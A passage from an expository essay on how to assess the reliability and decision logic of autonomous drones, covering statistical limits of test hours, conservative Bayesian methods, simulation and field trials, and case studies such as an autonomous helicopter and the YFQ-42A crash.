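Collision avoidance raises a related problem, because a drone that swerves and isn't hit may not have needed to swerve. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how assessors of self-driving cars use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Their conclusion about whether the intervention was needed depends partly on the quality of the reconstruction.

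### What counting can't reach

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, wrote about software whose failure can kill people, such as airliner flight controls. A common requirement was a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean of about 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would be expected after 114 years. They concluded that no statistical method could confirm a probability that low.

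Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how a clean run changes a person's beliefs. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further *t* clean hours after *T* clean hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*), so the system has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. After 3,000 clean hours, the patrol drone has a 99.2 per cent chance of completing its next patrol but only a 56 per cent chance of completing the next 100. One failure during the test squares both probabilities, lowering them to 98.4 and 31 per cent. To expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure, an observer would first have to see a billion clean hours. Littlewood and Strigini said that the builders of such a system wouldn't know they had succeeded until after a very long period of use, not that such a system couldn't exist.

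*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To measure the rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96, and drive 8.8 billion miles. Drone planners often need this second calculation because they want to know the failure rate itself, not just an upper limit. For a patrol drone that fails once per 1,000 hours, 96 failures take 96,000 hours, or 200 days for the fleet of 20.

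The pessimism is justified, but it applies to very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli were arguing about rates below one failure per 10 million hours, and they called anything between that and one per 1,000 hours moderate. An unarmed drone over open sea may not need to do better than moderate, though that depends partly on the authorities who permit the flight. Testing alone is enough to show a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours. Showing one per 100,000 this way is just about possible for a large, long-running programme, and the arguments for reducing the test hours start to matter at that rate.

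### Starting from earlier evidence

Before a drone's first test, engineers have already analysed the code, tried the parts and perhaps flown a similar model for years. Assessors can use Bayesian inference to turn that knowledge into a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate before the test. They then adjust each probability according to how well that failure rate predicted the test result. The weakness of this method is that an assessor who wants the drone to pass can choose an optimistic prior.

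Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of limiting that freedom. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method searches through every prior consistent with them for the one that makes the drone look worst. Suppose the assessor's confidence is *a* that the failure rate is no higher than *λ*₀, and the claim to be shown is that it is no higher than a less demanding rate *λ*₁. After *T* clean hours, the confidence in the claim is at least

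*a* exp(−*λ*₀*T*) / [*a* exp(−*λ*₀*T*) + (1 − *a*) exp(−*λ*₁*T*)].

This formula comes from Salako and Muhammad and is converted here from individual decisions to flight hours. In the worst case, a good drone is only just as good as the assessor believes, and a bad one falls just short of the claimed reliability, so it has the best chance of getting through testing without a failure.

Suppose the patrol drone is claimed to fail once per 1,000 hours, and its engineers believe it fails only once per 10,000. If they are 90 per cent sure of that belief, they need 830 test hours without a failure to reach 95 per cent confidence in the claim. If they are 80 per cent sure, they need 1,730 hours. At 50 per cent they need 3,270, which is more than the simple 3/*T* rule requires, and at 95 per cent they need no test. Most of the saving in test time comes from the engineers' prior belief, so someone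 has to defend that belief.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90 per cent on its record alone, a company would need eight earlier drones that closely resembled the new one and had all met the target. Few companies have built eight similar drones, let alone tested each one enough to show that it fails no more than once per 10,000 hours.

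A more promising basis for the prior is a subsystem simple enough to check thoroughly. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), a reply to Kalra and Paddock, suggests using subsystems that do little more than bring a car to a safe stop, since engineers can build them without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods. This approach only partly applies to drones, because a fixed-wing drone can't pull over, and the nearest equivalents, circling or flying home, still depend on fuel and navigation.

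A failure during the test adds far more flying hours under this method than under the ordinary calculation. Suppose the engineers who were 90 per cent sure also accept that no drone of this kind fails less often than once per million hours. One failure then raises their requirement from 830 hours to about 7,660, compared with 4,740 under the ordinary calculation. Without this floor on the failure rate, no amount of further flying would restore their confidence, because the harshest reading of their belief is that a good drone never fails, so a single failure rules this drone out.

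Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare conservative Bayesian analysis with an ordinary Bayesian analysis that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely at the start. They consider software that acts on demand, and the target is a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. For the patrol drone, a demand might be an encounter with another aircraft. The ordinary analysis requires 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if there is one failure. One version of the conservative analysis requires 46,861 and 52,320, roughly ten and six times as many, because it does not assume more than the evidence supports.

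Their 2026 paper finds that even this caution can fail if the records are too crude. A warning system can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, but many logs note only that a failure occurred. The distinction makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can matter enormously. In one of their examples, a car's safety monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed, and a calculation that separated the two types of failure required roughly 10 trillion more to restore confidence. Calculations that ignored the type required about a thousandth of that, and so would have restored confidence much too soon. A patrol drone will make far fewer decisions, but its log should still record whether it missed a ship or reported one that wasn't there, which is easy to do. If old logs lack this detail, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible split between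 the two types and use the worst result.

### Growth curves

Developers usually repair faults during testing and then fly the new version, so the gaps between failures tend to get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those gaps to estimate the current failure rate, which lets developers use the hours flown by earlier versions. The Department of Defense lists growth curves for autonomous systems among its methods of data analysis.

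Reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system under test. After its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that show up often are found and repaired first. The rare ones that remain take longer to appear, and repairing each one improves reliability less. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

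Butler and Finelli assumed the most favourable case, in which a growth curve continues in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They took a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. On that assumption, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach airliner standards, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Growth curves are much more useful for a patrol drone with a target of one failure per 1,000 hours, because testers can keep observing failures and checking the curve against them.

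The assumption that repairs work is harder to justify. Most growth models treat every repair as perfect or let good and bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that only a long run without failures can rule this out. The assumption looks even weaker for a neural network. Correcting a rounding limit, as the D-21's engineers did, changes one rule, whereas retraining a ship classifier on pictures of ferries it got wrong changes thousands of internal numbers at once, so it may misclassify some tankers it used to recognise.

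### Pooling a fleet's hours

The quickest way to collect hours is to fly more drones. For comparison, Waymo's self-driving cars covered about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to company figures reported by IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers. That is nearly twice the annual distance of the 100-car fleet that Kalra and Paddock imagined. But those miles came from cars already in service, and Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a company could prove its cars safe before selling rides in them. Large surveillance drones are also much rarer than cars, so their hours will grow more slowly.

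Adding up hours assumes that the drones are alike and that each hour provides new information. Identical software helps with the first condition, but the second often fails. If 20 drones patrol the same sea on the same calm day, they face much the same inputs, so their 480 hours provide less evidence than 480 hours spread over a year. A rough correction from survey statistics replaces *n* related observations with *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 20 drones count as about seven, and the 625 days become almost five years.

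If an assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent, a long run of successes can lower their confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explores this effect. If one success makes the next more likely, a long clean run may only mean that the system has settled into easy conditions. A sufficiently cautious assessor then becomes more confident at first and less confident as the run goes on. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in 2026 for an assessor who was almost, but not completely, sure that outcomes were independent. It seems perverse to trust a drone less for flying well, and most assessors wouldn't. Still, it helps to record the conditions along with the hours, since a clean month of calm weather may amount to little more than one observation.

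Shared faults cause a different problem once the drones are in service. A coast guard might send two drones on an important patrol so that one can cover for the other. If each fails on 2.4 per cent of patrols, independently, both fail on about 0.06 per cent. If a tenth of each drone's failures come from a fault that brings down both together, the figure is about 0.28 per cent, five times as high. Even software written by separate teams tends to fail on the same difficult inputs, and two drones running the same software lack even that diversity. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than chance would explain.

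### When the software changes

After each software update, some or all of the old version's flight hours may no longer count as evidence for the new one. If none do, frequent updates limit the reliability a fleet can demonstrate. Twenty drones in continuous flight collect 3,360 hours in a week. With weekly updates, they can support a claim no better than one failure per 1,120 hours for each version, however many years they fly. With daily updates, the limit is one per 160 hours.

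Starting again from zero after a failure is too generous. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper takes up an older argument by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that a more cautious assessor counts the failure and assumes that the repair achieved nothing. In the example of 46 future demands, a team that restarts after a failure needs another 4,602 demands without a failure. If the failure came at the very end of the first attempt, the total is about 9,200 demands, slightly fewer than the 9,229 the team would need if it counted the failure. If the failure came early, the total is only about half of 9,229. Neither rule protects against a repair that makes the software worse.

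A middle course is to argue that the new version is at least no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a version of this argument to a self-driving car that stays in the same city while the season changes. The assessor may believe that failures are no more likely in spring and summer than they were in autumn and winter, and the calculation includes that belief, with a definite weight, alongside the new evidence. The same reasoning can apply to a change of software, though the effects of retraining a neural network are usually harder to identify than the effects of summer on a road.

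Suppose the patrol drone's assessors accept that the old version fails no more than once per 10,000 hours, which itself takes 30,000 clean hours to show, and are 90 per cent sure that an update has done no harm. By the earlier formula, they need only 830 clean hours on the new version to claim that it fails no more than once per 1,000 hours. The fleet of 20 can fly those hours in less than two days.

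This arrangement becomes less useful with each update. A drone that fails once per 9,000 hours is almost as likely to fly 830 hours without failure as one that fails once per 10,000, so a clean run of that length does little to restore the assessors' original confidence. If each update carries the same 10 per cent doubt, after five updates they are only 59 per cent sure that the drone is still as good as it was. They then need about 2,870 clean hours, close to what they would need if they ignored the old record. At that point the operator has to stop updating and fly one version for a long time.

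Operators can slow this down by updating the parts separately. If a new ship classifier can't affect the software that flies the aircraft, the hours already flown still count toward the flight software's record, and only the classifier needs a new one. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting different functions on physically separate hardware, partly so that an error in one can't spread to another. In 1993, they also noted that aircraft designers were planning to do the opposite by moving all of an aircraft's software onto a few large computers.

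## Which environments a test result covers

When testers measure a failure rate, they get an average over the conditions that happened to occur during the test. Suppose the patrol drone fails once per 4,000 hours in calm weather and once per 250 hours in rough weather. If testers fly nine-tenths of their hours in calm weather, they will measure

0.9/4,000 + 0.1/250 = 0.000625 failures per hour,

or one per 1,600 hours. If the coast guard then uses the drone through a winter in which 60 per cent of the hours are rough, the same sum gives one failure per 400 hours. The drone is the same and nobody made a mistake in the test, but the mix of weather has changed.

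If a test left out a condition, testers have no success rate for that condition to use in calculating the overall rate. Suppose tests support a 97.6 per cent chance of completing a patrol, but nobody has flown the drone near a jammer. If one patrol in 20 will meet a jammer, the evidence supports an overall success rate of only 0.95 × 97.6, or 92.7 per cent, because it supports no successes on those patrols. The drone may do better, but there is no test evidence that it will.

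### Writing the conditions down

A reliability claim needs a list of the conditions under which it holds, which engineers of self-driving cars call the operational design domain. The Department of Defense wants this list settled early in a programme, with the requirements, along with the decisions the system must make, the information it needs to make them and how testers will judge those decisions. The limits should be specific enough to check on the day of the flight, such as "wind up to 15 metres per second" rather than "moderate weather".

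Gaps are easier to see when the claimed conditions stand next to the tested ones. For the patrol drone, the list might begin like this:

| Factor | Claimed | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Up to 15 metres per second | Up to 12 metres per second |
| Light | Day and night | Day, and four nights |
| Visibility | Down to 2 km | Down to 5 km |
| Ships | Any vessel over 7 metres | Fishing boats, tankers and ferries |
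| Satellite navigation | Available | Available |
| Other aircraft | Any | Only aircraft that broadcast their position |

The gap in the last row is serious. Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues, in *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, point out that paragliders, birds and hobby drones broadcast nothing, so a drone has to find them with cameras, radar or microphones. Success in avoiding aircraft that do broadcast therefore doesn't show that a drone can handle mixed traffic. They add that the European Union's aviation regulator wants evidence from representative operating conditions as well as checks at the design stage. Bolck and colleagues helped to build a Swiss test facility and so have an interest in more testing, but the distinction between traffic that broadcasts and traffic that doesn't holds regardless.

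### Billions of cases

Coverage is the share of operating conditions that we have learned something about through testing. It differs from code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code has run during a test. A test on one sunny afternoon could run every line of the patrol drone's software but would include only one kind of weather.

The number of possible conditions multiplies with each added factor. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors, from humidity to the angle of the sun, and then adds terrain, background clutter such as vehicles and wildlife, adversaries, and friendly forces working alongside the drone. It estimates that the combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. If each factor has only three values, 20 factors give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion combinations, and 26 factors give about 2.5 trillion. Twenty drones, each trying one combination an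 hour, would need about 20,000 years to try all 3.5 billion.

Testers can cover every pair of values without trying every combination. For example, four factors with three values each make 81 combinations, but the nine flights below include each pair of values from different factors exactly once.

| Flight | Wind | Light | Visibility | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Day | Clear | Fishing boat |
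| 2 | Light | Dusk | Haze | Tanker |
| 3 | Light | Night | Rain | Ferry |
| 4 | Moderate | Day | Haze | Ferry |
| 5 | Moderate | Dusk | Rain | Fishing boat |
| 6 | Moderate | Night | Clear | Tanker |
| 7 | Strong | Day | Rain | Tanker |
| 8 | Strong | Dusk | Clear | Ferry |
| 9 | Strong | Night | Haze | Fishing boat |

Nine flights are enough to check for faults that occur every time two particular conditions coincide. For example, if the classifier always fails on ferries in haze, flight 4 will reveal it. The flights would miss a fault that occurs only with fishing boats at night in rain, because that combination is not among the 36 of 108 possible three-value sets they include. Nine flights are also far too few to measure a failure rate.

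Testers usually have to assume how a system will behave in conditions between the ones they tried. This is reasonable for a wing, because the physics is well understood. An engineer who has measured its lift at 50 and 70 metres per second can calculate the lift at 60. No equivalent theory exists for predicting the behaviour of a neural network, which may recognise a ferry in thin haze and in thick haze but miss it in between. This is one reason the Department of Defense considers coverage far harder to achieve for autonomous systems than for aircraft with a pilot.

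### From simulation to trials with users

Testers can cover a huge number of cases only by simplifying them, and the most realistic trials are too slow and expensive to cover many. Most programmes therefore need several methods, used roughly in the order below.

In simulation, the drone's software flies a virtual aircraft through a virtual world, often much faster than real time. The Department of Defense says this can cover trillions of scenarios. At one second of computing each, a trillion scenarios would take 100,000 processors about 116 days. A computer can generate the scenarios by randomly varying the light, weather and sensor noise. Simulated crashes damage no aircraft, and engineers can replay the same gust exactly to test a fix.

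A simulation can't show the effect of anything its makers left out, and drone simulators leave out a lot. Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), in *AutonomyLens*, note that simulators for self-driving cars can build on roads and traffic rules, while drones fly in open surroundings with shifting winds, unreliable satellite signals and other agents that follow no such rules. Some widely used simulators produce good camera images but can't change the environment during a flight. Simulators also simplify the ground. Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, built a terrain model for small search drones partly from US government elevation data, which has a resolution of 1 to 10 metres. A sharp ridge that falls between two data points is missing from the model, so a drone could fly a route safely in simulation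 and hit the ridge in a real flight.

**Hardware in simulation.** Engineers put the real autopilot, satellite receiver or camera mount on a bench and connect it to the simulator, which sends the signals the hardware would receive in flight. Russell Bernal and colleagues use this stage to find delays, drifting calibration and components that don't work together. Delays matter because the software has to match each picture to the drone's position when the camera took it. At 60 metres per second, a half-second mismatch puts a ship 30 metres from its true position. Running the software on the drone's own computer also shows whether it makes decisions in time. This kind of test could have exposed the D-21's rounding fault, which didn't appear on the planners' larger computer, but it can't show how salt spray affects the lens.

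**Surrogate aircraft.** Testers can fly new software on another aircraft before the intended one is ready, or before they are willing to risk it. The Department of Defense suggests starting with something as simple as a foam hobby aircraft, then moving to a small drone and then to the X-62A, a modified fighter. These flights test the software in real wind, vibration and sensor noise, but not with the weight, speed and handling of the aircraft it will eventually fly. A small surrogate may also be unable to carry a powerful enough computer.

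In **range flights**, the actual drone flies, but the test team arranges what it will encounter. For example, the team can anchor a 7-metre boat at a known distance and check whether the drone finds it. Knowing the right answer is a great advantage, because in service often nobody does. But range flights cover few cases, all in the climate of one test range, and they produce few surprises because the team chose the cases.

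**Mixed live and simulated trials.** Some encounters are too dangerous or expensive to stage even on a range. In live, virtual and constructive testing, a real drone flies while computers add simulated targets or threats. Virtual elements are simulated vehicles controlled by real people, while constructive elements have simulated operators too. The patrol drone could meet a simulated airliner head-on a hundred times without endangering anyone. But if the computer inserts the airliner as a ready-made radar track, the trial tests only the avoiding turn, not whether the radar would have detected the airliner.

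In **adversarial tests**, people or software try to make the drone fail. They might jam its link, feed it false positions or search a simulator for a combination of glare and waves that hides a boat. Each failure they find is useful, but the share of tests that fail does not estimate the drone's failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers looked for the worst cases. If they find no failures, the result is only as reliable as their guesses about what a real opponent would try.

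In the final stage, trials with users, coast guard crews fly the patrols they would fly in service, among ships that nobody has placed there for the test. These trials are best at revealing confusing displays, unrealistic plans and uses the designers never considered. They cover rare conditions poorly, since a three-week trial in June won't include winter storms. The Department of Defense cites failures too rare to show up in any trial as another reason to continue testing once a system is in service.

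### Choosing the cases and checking the simulator

Testers can use simulation to decide which real flights to make. A team might run a million simulated encounters on the ship classifier alone, then drop the cases it always gets right or always gets wrong, because flying those would teach them little. They would then make most of their real flights in conditions where a small change alters the outcome. To find the strongest wind in which the camera still gives usable pictures, testers could try 16 metres per second, then 8 or 24 depending on the result, and keep halving the gap. Five flights would narrow a range of 0 to 32 metres per second to an interval of 1 metre per second, if each result is clear.

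Flights near the boundary will fail much more often than ordinary patrols. To calculate a reliability figure from these flights, testers have to weight each condition by how often it will occur in service, as in the sum for calm and rough weather. Agreeing on those weights can be harder than flying the tests, because nobody knows how often drones will encounter jamming next year.

Agrawal and colleagues treat the choice of the next test as a question of how to use limited testing resources. Another run can explore new conditions or help isolate the cause of an earlier failure, and testers also need a rule for when to stop. In their design, *AutonomyLens*, a language model proposes the next test. If a search drone loses sight of a missing person near trees, during gusts and with a poor satellite signal, the model might suggest a test with stronger gusts or an earlier loss of signal. A developer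 reviews each proposal because the model may give a confident but wrong explanation of the failure. The design is at an early stage, and Agrawal and colleagues report no trials of it.

All of this depends on the simulator being accurate. To validate it, testers run the same cases in simulation and in live flight and compare the results. The Department of Defense asks them to compare the spread as well as the average. For example, the simulated patrol drone might detect ships at an average of 10 kilometres with a standard deviation of 0.5 kilometres, while the real one averages 9.8 kilometres with a standard deviation of 1.6. The averages nearly agree, but if the distances follow a normal distribution, a ship would get within 8 kilometres undetected about once in 30,000 encounters with the simulated drone and about once in eight with the real one.

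When simulated and live results differ, the simulator usually rests on a bad assumption. Engineers then correct the model and rerun the earlier batches. When the results match, they support the simulator only for the conditions in which testers compared them. If all the live flights took place in clear air, testers can't tell whether the simulator models fog accurately, however many more simulations they run. The Department of Defense also recommends that government testers use government-owned simulators, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the developer's goals.

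### A helicopter that chose its own landing spots

A grid of conditions includes only the factors and values that someone thought to list. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu describe an autonomous helicopter that encountered conditions nobody had listed.

The aircraft was a UH-1 utility helicopter whose job was to bring supplies to US Marines in the field. Aurora Flight Sciences had fitted it with software, developed for the Office of Naval Research, that picks a landing spot on unprepared ground and lands there. A laser scanner maps the ground in three dimensions from about 60 metres up. The software looks for a spot 20 metres clear of obstructions, with a slope of less than 3 degrees, which is half the helicopter's limit. It estimates the wind from the aircraft's drift, plans an escape route and breaks off the approach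 if something enters the landing area. A test pilot on board could take over.

Costello and colleagues later judged 21 flights from this demonstration programme as if they were formal tests. They treated six flights in Virginia, in December 2017 and January 2018, as developmental testing. The team there scripted each flight, placing equipment cases in known positions and driving a golf cart into the landing area during approaches. The helicopter turned away from the golf cart and made 33 autonomous landings without a safety problem, against a pass mark of 25. By the same reasoning as for clean flight hours, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of an unsafe landing in those conditions was below about 9 per cent.

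The software stopped looking as soon as it found an acceptable spot, even if a better one was nearby. On the first flight, it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both spots met every requirement in its program, but the pilot still had to move the helicopter.

The other 15 flights, in April and May 2018, took place around a Marine exercise at Twentynine Palms in the California desert. This time Marines chose the landing areas, and any objects there were left in place. The helicopter made 46 more autonomous landings. The developers had worried that dust from the rotor would block the laser scanner's view, but the software landed the helicopter successfully even when the pilot considered the ground completely obscured.

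Plants and sandbags caused problems because the software treated anything about 28 centimetres high as an obstacle. The desert is full of shrubs and tumbleweed, and on the first flight there, only two of the four landing areas the software assessed met its requirements, though the pilot thought a skilled crew could have landed. A trained pilot would have ignored many of the plants, knowing that the rotor's downdraught would blow them aside. At a dirt runway, Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags, as is standard practice, but the software classed the sandbags as obstacles and chose somewhere else. On a later flight, carrying water that Marines needed, the pilot had to land by hand.

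Senior naval officers who certify helicopter pilots agreed unanimously that the software did not meet their standard for making a pilot's decisions. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy's aviation command would not have cleared it for the mission. None of its decisions would have been unsafe, but it turned down or misplaced landings that a pilot would have made. A count of 79 autonomous landings with no safety problem therefore does not reveal this failure. A patrol drone could fail in the same way if it correctly classified every ship it reported but left out all the difficult ones.

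That verdict was partly subjective, and the same test pilot flew all 21 flights. The designers had also chosen wide safety margins for a demonstration and never intended the software for service. Narrower margins would have let it land in more places, but it still would not have recognised a row of sandbags as an instruction. The scripted flights tested only a short list of obstacles, all of them objects that were simply in the way, so extra landings among equipment cases, however many, would not have exposed the problem.

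### From the test range to the field

Jamming is another condition that a test range may leave out. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, included it in a four-day trial in Alaska. The unit was looking for cheap, long-range attack drones that keep working through jamming and false navigation signals. UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused* quotes Trent Emeneker, who leads several of the unit's autonomy projects: "We are just really far behind, and we have to catch up." This is one official's judgement of American drones in general, so a buyer can't tell from it how often a particular drone would get through. The trial was still more useful than a smooth demonstration without jamming, because the organisers learned of the weakness during a test rather than a war.

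Larger trials followed in 2026 under the Drone Dominance Program, through which the Pentagon aims to acquire more than 200,000 small drones, mainly one-way attack models. These drones are armed, and in the first competition pilots steered them through an onboard camera, so the results provide little evidence about software flying alone.

The first competition, or "Gauntlet", was held at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March. About 100 military users had two hours' training and then had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Using people with so little practice was a strength of the test, since makers usually demonstrate their drones with experts. Skycutter, a British company, won with 99.3 points, about 12 more than the runner-up (DefenseScoop, 2026). Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine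 duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) quotes its operations director: "We just aced every mission profile they gave us." The organisers chose those profiles, so the result may not apply to other kinds of mission.

The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, involved 1,858 flights by 23 models from 19 companies. According to officials quoted by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in the first round had reached 10. These results may not be directly comparable, because the first-round figure is a share of drones and the second-round figure is a number of models. A model could reach 15 kilometres once and fall short on its next nine flights. The drones probably improved, but nobody can calculate by how much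 because the officials gave no success rate per flight.

Organisers had also planned a harder second round. DroneXL (2026) reported that it would include satellite navigation denial, jamming and other electronic warfare, and UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) reported that it would add night flying and confined urban spaces. Officials did not mention jamming when they announced the distances, so the 15-kilometre result is no evidence that the drones can withstand it. Skycutter's drone can avoid radio jamming because a pilot can control it through a fibre-optic cable, but this is practical only for short attack flights, not for a drone that patrols 5,184 kilometres.

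A long test record for one aircraft may not apply to another, even one from the same company. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says that nobody was hurt but the aircraft was a total loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that a review by the company and the Air Force found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software.

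In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, says its standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours over nearly 700,000 flights. That is about 13 hours a flight, mostly on long-endurance drones that manoeuvre gently. The fighter has to turn sharply without overstressing its airframe, so engineers designed a new autopilot, which had made only about 43 flights when Alexander spoke. One failure in 43 flights is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 11 per cent. The standard autopilot's record can't lower that figure much, because the fighter uses a different autopilot.

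Alexander replied, "There was an issue with it. We found it, we fixed it," and added that the customer wanted the company to move quickly. The usual defence of failures in testing is that they help systems improve, and here it is a good one. The crash hurt nobody, exposed a specific fault and led to a repair within weeks. A programme that never crashes a prototype may be avoiding the hard cases. But although this justifies the testing, it doesn't show that the aircraft is reliable. The repair deals with one fault, in conditions that the test happened to include, and the corrected autopilot still needs its own flight record.

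### When the mission changes

Users can also change the conditions after testing has finished. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS. It was designed for low-intensity conflict, but commanders later need it in a major war where the enemy blocks the signal. Armed forces have always found new uses for their equipment. Aircrews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, and they could see when the new technique wasn't working. A drone out of contact has no crew to improvise or notice a problem, so testers have to find out beforehand whether the new use is sound.

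If the patrol drone had to work without satellite navigation, some of its test results would still apply. Its classifier could still tell a tanker from a ferry. But with an inertial system that drifts by 2.8 kilometres an hour, like the D-21's, a ship it reported after six hours could be 17 kilometres from the stated position. The drone would also have to stay further from the border and find its runway some other way.

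Testers could build on the existing flights. If the nine flights in the earlier table all took place with satellite navigation, three more without it could pair the loss of signal with every wind, light level, visibility and type of ship. Repeating all nine without satellite navigation would combine the loss of signal with every pair of those values. The Department of Defense warns against too much retesting as well as too little, because an outdated or excessive test programme can delay a drone that would have worked. Until testers have flown the new cases, an authority can still permit patrols where satellite navigation is available, because the existing evidence applies there.

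## How judging the decision logic differs from measuring reliability

Evaluators can test whether a drone copes with new conditions by flying it in them, or they can work out how it makes decisions and predict what it will do. The decision logic is the process, written by programmers or learned from data, that turns what the drone senses into what it does or reports. Measuring reliability shows how often the result is acceptable, while judging the logic means asking whether the drone reaches that result by a process that fits the task.

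The naval officers who turned down the autonomous helicopter were judging its logic. It had made 79 landings without a safety problem, but the officers did not think it chose its landing spots as a pilot should.

| | Reliability | Decision logic |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Results over many flights | The process behind each result |
| Evidence | Hours flown, successes and failures | Program code, logs of internal states, proofs, tests that change one input at a time |
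| Typical failure | The task goes wrong too often | The task goes right for a reason that won't last |
| What it lets users predict | How often the drone will fail in conditions like those of the test | Which changes in conditions will make it fail, but not how often |

An engineer who read the D-21's navigation program closely could have worked out, without launching anything, that its 10-mile limit was too tight for an 11.6-mile error. But the program contained no information about how often the parachute would fail.

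Whether a process fits the task depends on the stated conditions. Location is a legitimate clue to a ship's type, and human analysts use it too. A program that relied heavily on location might work well for years in a strait where tankers have to keep to a marked lane, but it would be unsound in waters where their routes are unrestricted.

### Four combinations

A drone's logic can be sound or unsound, and the drone can be reliable or unreliable, so there are four combinations.

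The patrol drone is both sound and reliable. It recognises ships by their hulls, turns for home when its fuel requires it, and has an engine that rarely fails. It should keep performing as well as it has, and there is some reason to expect the same in waters where nobody has tested it.

A drone can make good decisions and still be unreliable. If its engine fails on average once per 240 hours, about one 24-hour patrol in ten will end in a crash at sea, assuming a constant failure rate. The drone needs a mechanic, and retraining its software would waste money. A loose camera connection can also make the drone unreliable, because sound decision logic can't make up for missing pictures.

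A drone can be reliable even though its decision logic is unsound. Suppose it identifies ships by where they are, in a sea where that happens to work, and so does well in every test. This combination is dangerous for a drone out of contact, because location can stop being a good clue during a patrol and nobody will see the first mistakes.

An unsound and unreliable drone uses a bad rule and gets bad results. This is usually the easiest problem to deal with, because ordinary testing exposes it before anyone relies on the drone.

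### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose a coast guard tests two ship classifiers on the same 1,000 ships, 500 of them fishing boats and 500 tankers. Each identifies 980 correctly. The first uses the shape of the hull. The second labels everything within 20 kilometres of the shore as a fishing boat and everything further out as a tanker. It learned this rule from examples in which the rule nearly always held. The rule nearly always holds in the test as well, because 490 of the fishing boats are inshore and 490 of the tankers are offshore.

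Counting can't distinguish the two, because both have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 97 to 99 per cent, and another 100,000 ships from the same waters would only narrow the interval.

Then the fish move, and 400 of the 500 fishing boats follow them out beyond 20 kilometres. The hull classifier should still get about 980 right, since the hulls haven't changed. The location classifier gets 590 right (100 fishing boats and 490 tankers), compared with about 500 for a coin toss. It now labels 890 ships as tankers, and 45 per cent of those labels are wrong.

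Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem underspecification. Several rules fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the training determines which one the software learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes three types of stress test that can reveal differences between these rules from the software's outputs alone.

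A stratified test splits the results into groups. Of the original 1,000 ships, 20 were in an unusual place (10 fishing boats offshore and 10 tankers inshore). The location classifier got all 20 wrong. The hull classifier probably got 19 or 20 right, if its errors don't depend on distance. So the coast guard already had the evidence and only needed to group the results by distance from the shore.

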